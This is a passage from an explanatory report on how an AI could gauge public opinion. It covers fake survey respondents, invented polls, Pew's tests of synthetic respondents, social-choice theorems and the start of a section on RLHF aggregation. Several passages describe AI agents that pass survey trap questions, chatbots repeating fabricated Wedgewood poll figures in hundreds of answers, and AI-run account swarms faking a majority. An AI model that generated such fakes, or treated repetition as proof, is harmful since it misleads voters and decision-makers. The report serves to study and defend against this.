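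- Automated prescreening, a commercial service, asks a few questions before the survey starts and checks the respondent's device and location.
- Voter file matching asks for a name and address and looks for them in a national database of registered voters. Anyone without a match is removed.

Mercer could not know for certain which respondents were bogus, so he compared several signs of bad data before and after each method.

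| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18 per cent | 48 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Gave a nonsensical or otherwise suspect written answer | 12 per cent | 7 per cent | 5 per cent | almost unchanged |
| Average advantage of an answer listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
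| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

The fourth row measures inattention, since people who read the options should give the same answer in any order. On one question, 43 per cent chose the option that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when it came first, and 34 per cent chose it when it came second. That difference is larger than the drop in the city's poll, and the firm could produce it just by reordering the options.

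Voter file matching made most of these problems worse because it removed the wrong people. About half the sample refused to give a name and address. Only 3 per cent of those who refused said yes to nearly everything, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed to give their details. Honest people were apparently more protective of their privacy. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a registered voter, who may have been someone else.

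The last row shows that every method of screening made the estimate of the vote less accurate, since Trump won the election by about two points. The genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters and the most obviously bogus ones favoured Trump by about 30 points, so the two errors had roughly cancelled out before screening. In an earlier survey about the 2020 election, the same kind of bogus respondent had favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suspects that many of them name whoever won. If so, they might also exaggerate a change of opinion by switching to whichever side the news describes as ahead.

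Bogus respondents also tend to claim that they are young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers are keen to recruit both groups. If the city's firm struggles to reach young residents and gives extra weight to each one who responds, it may also give fake answers more influence over the results.

Mercer's survey took place before AI agents became a serious concern. He classified only 1 per cent of the written answers as probably AI-generated, though he may have missed subtler ones. The trap questions caught people who weren't paying attention, but they would probably not have caught Westwood's agent, which never claimed to have had an impossible experience.

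### Polls without interviews

Anyone who wants to mislead an AI about public opinion can invent survey results without asking anyone. At least two organisations did this during the 2026 American election campaigns.

Median Strategies began posting on social media on 9 August, with about 20 followers. Its first poll, of the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, showed Francesca Hong leading by more than 20 points, but she lost. The day after admitting that it had "got Wisconsin wrong", the firm released a poll of the Los Angeles mayoral race that showed the incumbent, Karen Bass, leading by nearly 12 points. Bass's campaign shared it as a sign of momentum, and the *California Post* based a story on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Poll showing Bass leading Raman by double digits was bogus, company says* (2026) reports that the firm admitted on 17 August, after repeated questions from the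 newspaper, that the poll was fake, and called the whole thing a "short term social experiment".

Median claimed to have questioned 560 voters, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, which is what the standard formula gives for 560 people. The formula uses only the sample size, so the margin can be calculated even if nobody was questioned.

According to AP's *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), two of the best-known poll trackers, the *New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne, left out Median's polls because the firm had not disclosed basic facts such as who ran it. FiftyPlusOne's head of research, Mary Radcliffe, had asked where Median got its voter file and which company had carried out part of the fieldwork, and received no reply. She admitted that a better-prepared hoaxer might have given her plausible answers.

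Wedgewood Polls appeared in June with a poll of a Senate primary in Louisiana and published many more during the autumn. The *New York Times*, FiftyPlusOne and other trackers included its figures, and it went undetected for about four months. On 15 October it gave FiftyPlusOne its raw data. The site examined the data and asked for comment, and on 20 October Wedgewood admitted that it had "no history, formal credentials, or real data" behind most of its releases. One tracker, Decision Desk HQ, then removed 17 Wedgewood polls.

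### One invention, hundreds of answers

By then chatbots were quoting Wedgewood's figures. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports results from a project that was already monitoring what AI platforms tell voters. The project put common questions about 63 close races to seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and ordinary Google Search, and gathered 151,872 answers between 24 July and 20 October. Of these, 869 quoted a Wedgewood poll, across 15 of the 63 races.

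That is only about one answer in 175, but the share was much higher for some races. In the Georgia races, the project found 122 answers that used Wedgewood's figures. Of these, 34 presented Wedgewood's poll as the latest available, and 23 gave its sample size. None of those the project reviewed questioned the pollster. Copilot repeated the false figures most often, in 298 answers, and Gemini least often, in 13.

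The platforms took the numbers from sites that list polls, such as 270toWin, cited in 481 of the answers, and RealClearPolling, cited in 261. None of the platforms cited Wedgewood's own website. A user who compared three chatbots and checked the sites they cited could have found half a dozen sources in agreement, all repeating numbers that one firm had invented, much as the later speakers at the public meeting repeated the first two.

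The count is preliminary and covers answers, not the people who read them, so it cannot show whether the false polls affected anyone's vote. It also stops on the day of the confession, so it does not show how quickly the platforms removed the figures. It does show how an AI that looks up public opinion on the web could mistake repetition of the same figures for evidence that they are correct.

Fake accounts can create a false majority without any poll. One person with a language model could fill the city's consultation page with hundreds of objections to the road charge, each in a different style. Researchers call a group of AI-run accounts that coordinate like this an AI swarm. An AI that counted the objections would find a surge of opposition, and so would residents who read them. Some of those residents might then turn against the charge themselves, so part of the shift would be real by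 the time the city deleted the accounts. Similarly, listeners in Salganik and Watts's experiment came to prefer songs with falsely inflated download counts.

### Asking a model what people think

Some companies use synthetic respondents openly. They give a language model a description of a person, ask it to answer a survey as that person would, and repeat this thousands of times. The method, also called silicon sampling, is fast and cheap, and it avoids refusals to answer.

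Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) is a demanding test of simulated survey respondents. It used three surveys that members of Pew's panel had completed between January and April 2026. For each member, the researchers created a "digital twin", a simulated respondent with that person's characteristics. The largest simulation had 6,700 twins, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released early that year, answered the same questions at roughly the same time as the people had. The researchers could weight the twins like real respondents.

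Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of the questions. The simulation put approval of President Trump at 46 per cent when the real figure was 34, although the model could have learned from years of polls on that question. It put the share of Americans who said they had heard a lot about data centres at 3 per cent, when the real figure was 25.

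In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), minority opinions tended to disappear from the simulated responses. On nearly half of the questions, at least one answer attracted no simulated respondents. The simulation put the share of Americans who think abortion should generally be legal at 62 per cent, close to the true 60. But no simulated respondent said abortion should be illegal in all cases, a view that 11 per cent of real respondents held. On trade between the United States and China, 98 per cent of simulated respondents thought China gained more. Only 42 per cent of real respondents thought so, and 19 per cent weren't sure.

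This would be a serious problem in the road-charge example. A simulation that gives most residents the typical answer for their age and district would leave out the nurse who opposes the charge only at night, and anyone else whose view is unusual for their group.

An average error of 12 points would matter less if it stayed constant, like a house effect, but Pew's results suggest it is unlikely to. The errors were hard to predict even within one subject. The simulation somewhat overstated how many people worried about the cost of healthcare and greatly understated how many worried about the price of electricity.

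They also depended on the model. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the January survey. Their average errors were similar, 11.4 and 13.3 points, but they described very different countries:

| Share of adults who say that | Real respondents | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| they are dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69 per cent | 70 per cent | 100 per cent |
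| there are clear solutions to most big issues facing the country | 56 per cent | 25 per cent | 57 per cent |
| their side in politics has been losing more often than winning | 63 per cent | 63 per cent | 100 per cent |

If a company replaced one model with the other between two weekly surveys, dissatisfaction would appear to jump by 30 points. Simulating more respondents would not fix this. With 100,000 of them, the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.3 points, but that formula assumes a sample drawn from the public, and nobody has drawn one.

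Simulated answers are least reliable for detecting a recent change in opinion, which is where the city would need them most. Suppose residents have turned against the charge because the bus lanes never opened. A model with no information about the bus lanes will predict last year's opinion. If someone adds this information to the prompt, the model can estimate how residents will react, but that estimate is not evidence that opinion has shifted.

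The multilevel regression in the Xbox study also filled gaps with estimates, but these were based on other answers to the same survey and changed when those answers changed. A language model's predictions come mostly from text written earlier.

### Where simulation comes closer

*Simulating Public Opinion* cites more encouraging earlier studies, in which language models reproduced the opinions of social groups when given suitable background information. A group's average opinion is easier to predict than its members' opinions, because errors about individuals can cancel out. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they represented.

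Elections may suit simulation better than most subjects, because party and past results are strong predictors of how people will vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic polls with real ones in 14 races. For the gap between the two main candidates, the root-mean-square error (a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight) was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for averages of real polls taken on the same day.

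Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small sample. But even if the result is accurate, an error of 8.3 points on the gap between candidates is about 4 points on one candidate's share, far less than the 12-point average error in Pew's test. A model estimating opinion on a road charge would have no comparable history of votes to draw on.

Pew expects that newer models and methods could reduce the errors, and more capable models than the two it tested already exist. But its digital twins depended on long surveys that real people had filled in. If cities and companies stopped asking people, they would gradually lose the data that simulations need and any way to tell when the simulations were wrong.

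Pew itself uses AI to sort written answers into categories. Mercer used GPT-4o for this, and it agreed with human coders on 89 per cent of a test set after he and his colleagues had corrected its instructions several times. The city could likewise use a model to sort real residents' comments, or to test a questionnaire for confusing questions before sending it out, and residents would still supply the opinions in both cases.

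### Choosing who may answer

The strongest protection against fake respondents is to not let people sign themselves up. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, then in charge of its methods, explains that Pew recruits its panel by picking home addresses at random from a national list and mailing invitations to them. Each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average. A member could still ask a chatbot for answers, but that would affect only one person's responses. On an opt-in site, five bot accounts that each completed 200 surveys a day at a dollar apiece would earn about $30,000 a month.

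The arithmetic is similar for an attacker with political motives. Suppose the city has 500,000 adults and its firm writes to 20,000 of them each week, of whom 1,000 reply. Each adult has a 4 per cent chance of being invited each week. An attacker would have to intercept the post of about 3,250 residents to place 130 fake answers in the sample, whereas 130 false accounts might be enough in an opt-in poll.

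Inviting people at random doesn't correct differential nonresponse, and it is slow and expensive. A city that wanted daily results would be tempted to use an opt-in panel, which collects more answers but makes it much harder to be sure who gave them.

Identity checks can help if they are done when people join a panel. Zhang and colleagues concluded that enrolment procedures on the platforms with the lowest failure rates seemed to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. Most research platforms require very little proof that a participant is human, according to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*. Mercer's results for voter file matching show that asking for a name and address in the middle of a survey works much less well.

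It could also discourage honesty. A resident who hides her opposition to the charge from her neighbours is unlikely to reveal it on a form that bears her name. The city's firm could print a single-use code in each letter and store the answers separately from the list of codes. The firm could then confirm that each answer came from an invitation without seeing who wrote it.

Detection tests remain useful as a second safeguard. They work best when nobody knows them in advance, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing them. Their survey also showed how much undetected fakes can distort results. It asked how ethical it is to let AI complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference from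 the in-person average could have been due to chance.

### Checking the pollster

None of this helps if the firm invents its results, but the two hoaxes of 2026 suggest that demanding basic disclosure and examining raw data do. The first was enough to keep Median out of the main averages, and the second exposed Wedgewood within five days. Raw data are harder to fake than a headline figure because thousands of individual answers have to be consistent with one another. But Westwood's agent can produce consistent answers, so this check may become less reliable.

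Radcliffe's question about who had carried out the fieldwork is harder to evade, because answering it means naming a separate company that can confirm or deny the story. The city could ask its polling firm who did the fieldwork, how many letters were sent and how many replies came back, and then call the printer to check.

The AI can also rely on several sources, so that an attacker would have to corrupt more than one to mislead it. Suppose five polls put support for the charge at 54, 53, 55, 54 and 40 per cent, and the last is fake. Their average is 51.2 per cent, but their median, the middle figure, is 54. To pull the median well below the genuine figures, an attacker would have to control three of the five polls.

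If each of five polls independently had a 5 per cent chance of being fake, the chance that at least three were fake would be about one in 860. If all five bought their respondents from the same panel, and that panel had a 5 per cent chance of being contaminated, the chance would be one in 20, the same as for a single poll. Finding the same polls on five websites does not reduce the risk.

The sources therefore also need to be independent in how they find respondents, who collects the answers and who pays. For the road charge, the AI could compare the weekly poll with a postal survey by another firm and with interviews in person, provided each included enough people. If 200 residents interviewed in person showed 54 per cent support while the weekly poll showed 47, the gap would be only about 1.8 standard errors, which could still be chance. With 1,000 interviews, the same gap would be 3.1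 standard errors, and the city would have good reason to investigate how the weekly poll had found its respondents.

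## Rules for combining preferences and how easily their results flip

Even if every answer comes from a real resident, the AI needs an aggregation rule to turn individual preferences into one decision. With two options, such as keeping or abolishing the road charge, majority rule is the natural choice. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one more vote break a tie. With three or more options, several rules are reasonable, and they can give different answers about which option wins and whether public opinion has shifted.

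### Three groups and three options

Suppose the city keeps the charge and asks residents how to spend the income. The north, the centre and the south of the city have equal populations, and everyone in each area has the same ranking:

| Area | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | buses | cycle lanes | road repairs |
| Centre | cycle lanes | road repairs | buses |
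| South | road repairs | buses | cycle lanes |

The north and the south prefer buses to cycle lanes, so buses beat cycle lanes by two to one. The north and the centre prefer cycle lanes to road repairs, so cycle lanes beat road repairs by two to one. But road repairs beat buses, also by two to one. Each resident has a consistent ranking, yet the majority preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the discovery to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

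If the city holds two votes in a row, the order decides the result. If residents first choose between buses and cycle lanes, buses win and then lose to road repairs. If they first choose between cycle lanes and road repairs, cycle lanes win and then lose to buses. The option left out of the first vote wins. An AI that used the first order in spring and the second in autumn would record a change of priorities from road repairs to buses, although nobody had changed their mind.

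When a large number of voters rank three options at random, majority voting produces a cycle about 9 per cent of the time, according to *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (O'Donnell, 2014). Real people don't rank options at random, so this figure is a benchmark and doesn't predict how often cycles would occur in any particular city.

### Arrow's theorem

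In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better rule could avoid this problem. He looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking, and he wanted it to meet five conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts that option higher.
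- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else wants.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions at once. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, always rank the options consistently from best to worst (allowing ties), place one option above another whenever everyone does, compare any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and not let one person's preferences always decide the result. Majority voting between pairs of options fails only the second condition, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

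D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, gives a short proof that builds on Condorcet's cycle and assumes for simplicity that nobody is indifferent between two options. D'Antoni considers any rule that meets all the conditions except perhaps the ban on dictators. Because of independence, the result between two options depends only on who prefers which. A group is "winning" if its members get their way when they all prefer one option and everyone else prefers the other. D'Antoni first shows that the same groups win whichever two options are compared, and that if a group does not win, the people outside it do. D'Antoni then chooses a winning group that contains no smaller winning group.

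1. Suppose this group has at least two members. Split it in two, call the parts North and South, and call everyone else Centre. Give them the rankings in the table above. Buses beat cycle lanes, because North and South together are a winning group. South cannot win alone, so North and Centre defeat it, and cycle lanes beat road repairs. North cannot win alone either, so Centre and South defeat it, and road repairs beat buses. The result is a cycle, which the second condition rules out.
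2. The group must therefore have a single member. Suppose some other group could win without her. Let her alone prefer buses to cycle lanes, let the other group alone prefer cycle lanes to road repairs, and let everyone prefer road repairs to buses. All three preferences prevail, which is again a cycle. So no group can win without her, and she is a dictator.

The argument needs a finite number of people, as any city has, because an infinite population may have no smallest winning group. Bonifacio (2026) notes in *Dictatorial profiles*, a more recent proof, that with infinitely many people the other conditions can hold without an individual dictator.

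A different proof, in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005), includes a step about an option that every resident ranks either first or last. Any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence and always yields a ranking must also rank that option first or last, even if residents are evenly split. If residents move it from last place to first one at a time, a single resident's move will carry it from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top.

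The theorem leaves a choice of which condition to give up. Allowing inconsistent ties in the collective ranking gains little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the only rules this adds, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed, give every member of some group a veto. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson, which is to weaken independence and let the comparison of two options depend partly on the others. Independence is also the hardest condition to defend. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have required the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot.

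### A hundred voters

The best-known rule that gives up independence is the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her third, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose 51 of 100 voters rank A over B over C, and 49 rank B over C over A. Then two voters switch from the first ranking to the second.

| | Before | After two voters move |
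|---|---|---|
| Voters who rank A over B over C | 51 | 49 |
| Voters who rank B over C over A | 49 | 51 |
| Majority winner | A | B |
| Borda points for A | 102 | 98 |
| Borda points for B | 149 | 151 |
| Borda points for C | 49 | 51 |
| Borda winner | B | B |

Given the same voters and the same change in their opinions, an AI that follows the majority would report that the public had switched from A to B, but an AI that uses Borda points would report that B was still well ahead. B does well under Borda because nobody ranks it last and nearly half of the voters rank A last.

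Borda also has a tipping point, but in a different place. If 66 voters rank A over B over C and 34 rank B over C over A, B wins by 134 points to 132. If one of the 34 switches to the first ranking, A wins by 134 to 133, though the majority for A is about two to one both before and after. Each rule is sensitive to changes near its own tipping point, so none is stable in all cases.

Because Borda gives up independence, an option with no prospect of winning can change who wins. If option C is removed from the original ballot, Borda becomes an ordinary vote between A and B, which A wins by 51 to 49. With C on the ballot, B wins, even though C gets only 49 points. A city could therefore change the result of its survey by adding an unpopular option, even if nobody's opinion changed.

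Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three established rules pick three different winners from the same 23 ballots:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

C wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C because it has the fewest first choices, and transfers its ballots to those voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The majorities form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest one, A's 12 to 11 win over B, and B wins.

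Now suppose that one of the four voters who rank C over A over B swaps her second and third choices. Under instant runoff, the winner changes from A to B. Under ranked pairs, B was already winning and still wins. Under Borda, B catches up with C, and they tie at 25 points.

Whether an AI reports a collective shift therefore depends partly on the rule it uses, even if its developers never consciously chose one. For example, An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that common methods of training AI on human preferences implicitly apply the Borda count. To avoid mistaking a change of winner for a change in public opinion, the AI can count how many individual preferences have changed. In the example with 100 voters, that count is two, whichever rule the AI uses.

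### Voting for something else

The A supporters in that example have a reason to misreport their preferences. Under Borda they lose by 149 points to 102, although they are a majority. If 48 of them claim to rank A over C over B, each moves a point from B to C, so B falls to 101 points and A wins with 102. An AI that tracked the points would see support for B fall by a third, although nobody's opinion of B had changed. The tactic is also risky, because if all 51 A supporters use it, C finishes with 100 points, only two behind A, even though no voter prefers C to B.

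Gibbard, in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved that under nearly every rule, a voter can sometimes get a result she likes better by submitting a false ranking. Their result applies to any rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, provided that at least three options can win and voters may have any ranking. The only exceptions are rules that make one voter a dictator, whose top choice among the possible winners always wins.

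The theorem shows that such situations exist, not that they are common. One resident among hundreds of thousands can rarely change the outcome, and doing so deliberately requires knowing roughly how everyone else will vote. But a weekly published poll provides much of that information, and a campaign can tell thousands of followers which ranking to submit. The city could remove voters' incentive to misstate their preferences by drawing one ballot at random and following it, since a voter whose ballot is drawn does best if it states her true first choice. In the example, however, A would then have a 51 per cent chance of winning and B a 49 per cent chance, so the decision could change from week to week by luck alone.

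### When preferences lie on a line

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem both assume that people may rank the options in any order, but on some questions people's rankings follow a pattern. The road charge is a single number, and most residents probably have a favourite level and like a charge less the further it is from that level in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the winner is the median of the voters' favourites.

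Suppose five residents favour charges of £0, £4, £6, £8 and £12. The median, £6, beats any lower charge by three votes to two, because the residents who favour £6, £8 and £12 all prefer it. It beats any higher charge by the same margin, because the residents who favour £0, £4 and £6 prefer it. So £6 wins whatever order the charges are voted on.

The mean of the five favourites is also £6, but it is much easier to manipulate. The resident who favours £12 can raise the mean to £12 by claiming to want £42. If the city uses the median, nobody can gain by misreporting. Her claim changes nothing because she was already above the middle. She could move the median only by claiming to want less than £6, which would lower the charge and leave her worse off.

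With an even number of voters, the city can add a fixed vote, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "phantom" voter. Hervé Moulin used this idea in 1980 to describe a class of rules that voters cannot manipulate. Phantoms can also slow change. If the city surveys 100 residents and adds nine fixed votes for the current charge of £6, the median of the 109 votes will rise above £6 only when at least 55 residents want a higher charge, much like a supermajority requirement.

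The median resists exaggeration, but a small change of opinion can still flip it. Suppose 51 of 100 residents want no charge and 49 want £10. The median is £0. If two residents switch from £0 to £10, the median rises to £10, while the mean rises only from £4.90 to £5.10. The median changes as abruptly as a majority vote when opinion clusters at two extremes, but it moves gradually when many people favour levels near the middle.

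Some preferences also have more than one peak. A resident might like a high charge that clears the roads, or no charge at all, but dislike a moderate one that costs her money and leaves her in traffic. When preferences cover two issues, such as the level of the charge and the area it covers, there is usually no median that beats every alternative, and cycles can return. Discussion may help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2013 work by Christian List and colleagues that found evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people closer to ranking the options along a single line, even if they still disagree about the best point on it.

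### Votes recorded wrongly

Even with two options and no strategy, errors in recording can change the winner. Suppose a very large number of people each choose between two options by tossing a fair coin, and a faulty system then records each vote wrongly with probability *e*, independently of the others. The probability that the recorded majority differs from the true one is

arccos(1 − 2*e*) / π

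Peres gives a short proof of this formula in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* and traces it to work by William Sheppard in 1899 and Georges Guilbaud in 1966. If each vote counts as +1 or −1, the sign of the total shows who won. The true and recorded totals have a correlation of 1 − 2*e*, and in a large electorate both follow the bell curve. They then behave like the projections of one random point onto two lines that meet at an angle *α*, where cos *α* = 1 − 2*e*. The result changes when the projections fall on opposite sides of the crossing point, which happens for a share *α*/180° of all directions. When 1 per cent of votes are wrong, the angle is 11.5 degrees and the result changes with a probability of about 6 per cent. At 10 per cent, the angle is 36.9 degrees and the probability is about 20 per cent.

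When the error rate *e* is small, the probability of a wrong result is roughly (2/π)√*e*, so cutting the error rate by a factor of 100 makes a wrong result only 10 times less likely.

Other rules respond differently. If one person decides everything, the result changes only when the system misrecords her vote, which happens with probability *e*. In a two-stage system, each district elects one side by majority and the side with more districts wins. With many equal districts, the probability of a changed result grows with the fourth root of *e*, according to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), because an error in a close district becomes an error in the final count. Applying the formula once for the districts and again for the final count gives the last column:

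| Votes recorded wrongly | One person decides | Simple majority | Majority of districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 6 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |

A dictatorship is the most stable of these rules, but that is not a good reason to adopt one. O'Donnell describes a theorem favouring majority rule that Elchanan Mossel and colleagues proved in 2005. Among rules that give neither side an advantage and no single voter more than a tiny influence, none is noticeably more stable against random errors than a simple majority.

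The coin tosses make the problem look worse than it usually is, because they almost guarantee a close vote. When a million people vote by tossing coins, the winner typically leads by about 1,000 votes. If the system gets 1 per cent of the votes wrong, it makes 10,000 mistakes, but these mostly cancel out and typically change the lead by about 200 votes. This changes the winner about 6 per cent of the time. A larger electorate doesn't help, because the typical lead and the typical change to it both grow with the square root of the number of voters.

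The risk that errors will flip a majority vote depends mostly on how close opinion is to an even split. For a given level of support, the majority's lead grows in proportion to the number of voters. If 54 per cent of a million residents support the road charge, their lead is 80,000 votes. With 1 per cent of the votes wrong, the recorded lead would be about 78,400, give or take a few hundred, so the wrong side would have practically no chance of winning. Even in a sample of 1,000 people with 540 supporters, errors in 10 per cent of the answers would hide the majority in the sample only about once in 3,000 polls. With 510 supporters, they would do so in nearly one poll in five.

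As with survey answers, errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Recording 7.5 per cent of supporters as opponents would erase a majority of 54 per cent.

When voters influence one another, a wide margin protects an AI against mistakes in counting votes but not against mistakes the voters made before they voted. *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* describes a model in which people's votes depend on signals in a way that makes them tend to vote alike. The winning margin is then so wide that randomly miscounting even 40 per cent of the votes almost never reverses the result, but small errors in the original signals can. The public meeting in which everyone repeated the first two speakers was an extreme case, because different journeys by those two residents could have turned a hundred noes into a hundred yeses.

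### Smooth rules and unavoidable jumps

When a rule must choose A or B and either can win, there is always some point at which a small change in preferences flips the result. Taking the mean of people's favourite charges avoids such jumps because the mean varies smoothly. But in 1980 the mathematician and economist Graciela Chichilnisky showed that jumps can't always be avoided, even when the outcome can vary smoothly.

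Suppose a city plans to move a bus station by one kilometre, and each resident has a favourite compass direction. No rule for combining these directions into one can meet three conditions at once. First, a small turn in one resident's direction should cause only a small turn in the result. Second, the rule should treat all residents alike. Third, if all residents want the same direction, the rule should choose it.

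Taking the average direction seems to work until wishes are opposed. If one resident wants to go due north and another almost due south but slightly to the east, the average is roughly east. If the second resident turns slightly to the west of south, the average jumps to roughly west. A cleverer rule would not help, as a short argument for two residents shows:

1. Let one resident's direction turn once around the compass while the other's stays still. The result moves without jumps and ends where it began, so it must have made some whole number of turns, *k*, which may be zero or negative.
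2. Because the rule treats the residents alike, the result also makes *k* turns when only the other resident's direction turns.
3. If both directions turn together, the result makes 2*k* turns.
4. But if the residents agree throughout, the result must follow them and make exactly one turn. No whole number *k* satisfies 2*k* = 1.

With *n* residents, the equation becomes *nk* = 1, which is impossible when *n* is two or more. The proof depends on the shape of the set of possible preferences. Directions form a ring, with a hole in the middle where a resident with no preferred direction would be. Preferences on a line have no such hole, and the mean meets all three conditions there.

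Jumps can be rare under Chichilnisky's result. An averaging rule, for example, jumps only where residents' wishes nearly cancel out. But for questions of this kind, any formula that avoids jumps entirely must give some people more say than others or sometimes override a unanimous wish. An AI can check how close current opinion is to a point where the result jumps and, if it is close, be wary of a sharp turn in the result.

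### Adding up utilities

Rankings do not show how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the example with 100 voters, the A supporters might find B almost as good as A or almost as bad as C. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a society should account for this by adding up everyone's utility, a number that measures how strongly a person prefers each outcome.

Gambles provide a way to measure it. Set a voter's utility at 1 for her favourite option and 0 for her least favourite. If she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of C, her utility for B is 0.3. Harsanyi assumed that each person chooses among gambles consistently, in the sense that she always prefers the one with the higher expected utility, and that society should do the same. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between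 two gambles, society should be too. In 1955 he proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's utility and *w*₁ is the weight it receives. Because expected utility is an average over the possible outcomes, a utility for society that depends only on individual utilities and averages in the same way must be a weighted sum of them. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi justified equal weights by appealing to impartiality, arguing that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose whatever gave the highest average utility.

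Economists have disputed the assumption that society should judge gambles as an individual does. In 1967 Peter Diamond pointed out that if two people have an equal claim to something that only one can have, many would think it fairer to toss a coin than to just give it to one of them. The sum of their expected utilities is the same either way.

The larger difficulty is comparing different people's utilities. Suppose 51 voters support A and 49 support B, and each voter's utility is 1 for the preferred option. A supporters have a utility of 0.3 for B, and B supporters have a utility of 0 for A. If all 100 voters have equal weight, A's total is 51 and B's is 51 × 0.3 + 49 = 64.3, so B wins. Now suppose the B supporters care only half as much about the outcome, so their utilities run from 0 to 0.5. B's total falls to 39.8 and A wins. The B supporters would make the same choices among gambles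 in both cases, because doubling or halving all of a person's utilities never changes which gamble she prefers. We therefore cannot tell from their choices which scale is right.

Arrow concluded that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, so he based his theorem on rankings alone. But people often compare how strongly others feel, and few would deny that the charge matters more to a nurse who pays it every night than to a neighbour who never drives. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1 avoids this comparison by treating the two as if they had the same amount at stake. The AI could instead ask residents how much they care, but anyone who wanted more influence would have a reason to exaggerate, and exaggeration distorts a sum as easily as it distorts the mean.

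## How AI developers combine people's preferences

A company that trains a language model on people's choices also applies an aggregation rule. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. The company collects many such comparisons from many people.
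2. The company uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores any possible answer by predicting how much people will like it.
3. The company trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered before.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices:

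P(*y* ≻ *y′*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))))

Here *r*(*y*) is the score, or reward, of answer *y*. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If one scores 1.1 higher, it predicts that people will choose it 75 per cent of the time. To fit the scores, the software gives every comparison a penalty of

log(1 + exp(−(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)))

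and looks for the scores with the lowest total. The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

When people really disagree, the software still produces a single set of scores, which is a compromise between them.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Under ideal conditions, this compromise ranks answers by their Borda scores. The Borda score of an answer is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer drawn at random. The ideal conditions are unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn answers and complete freedom to give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

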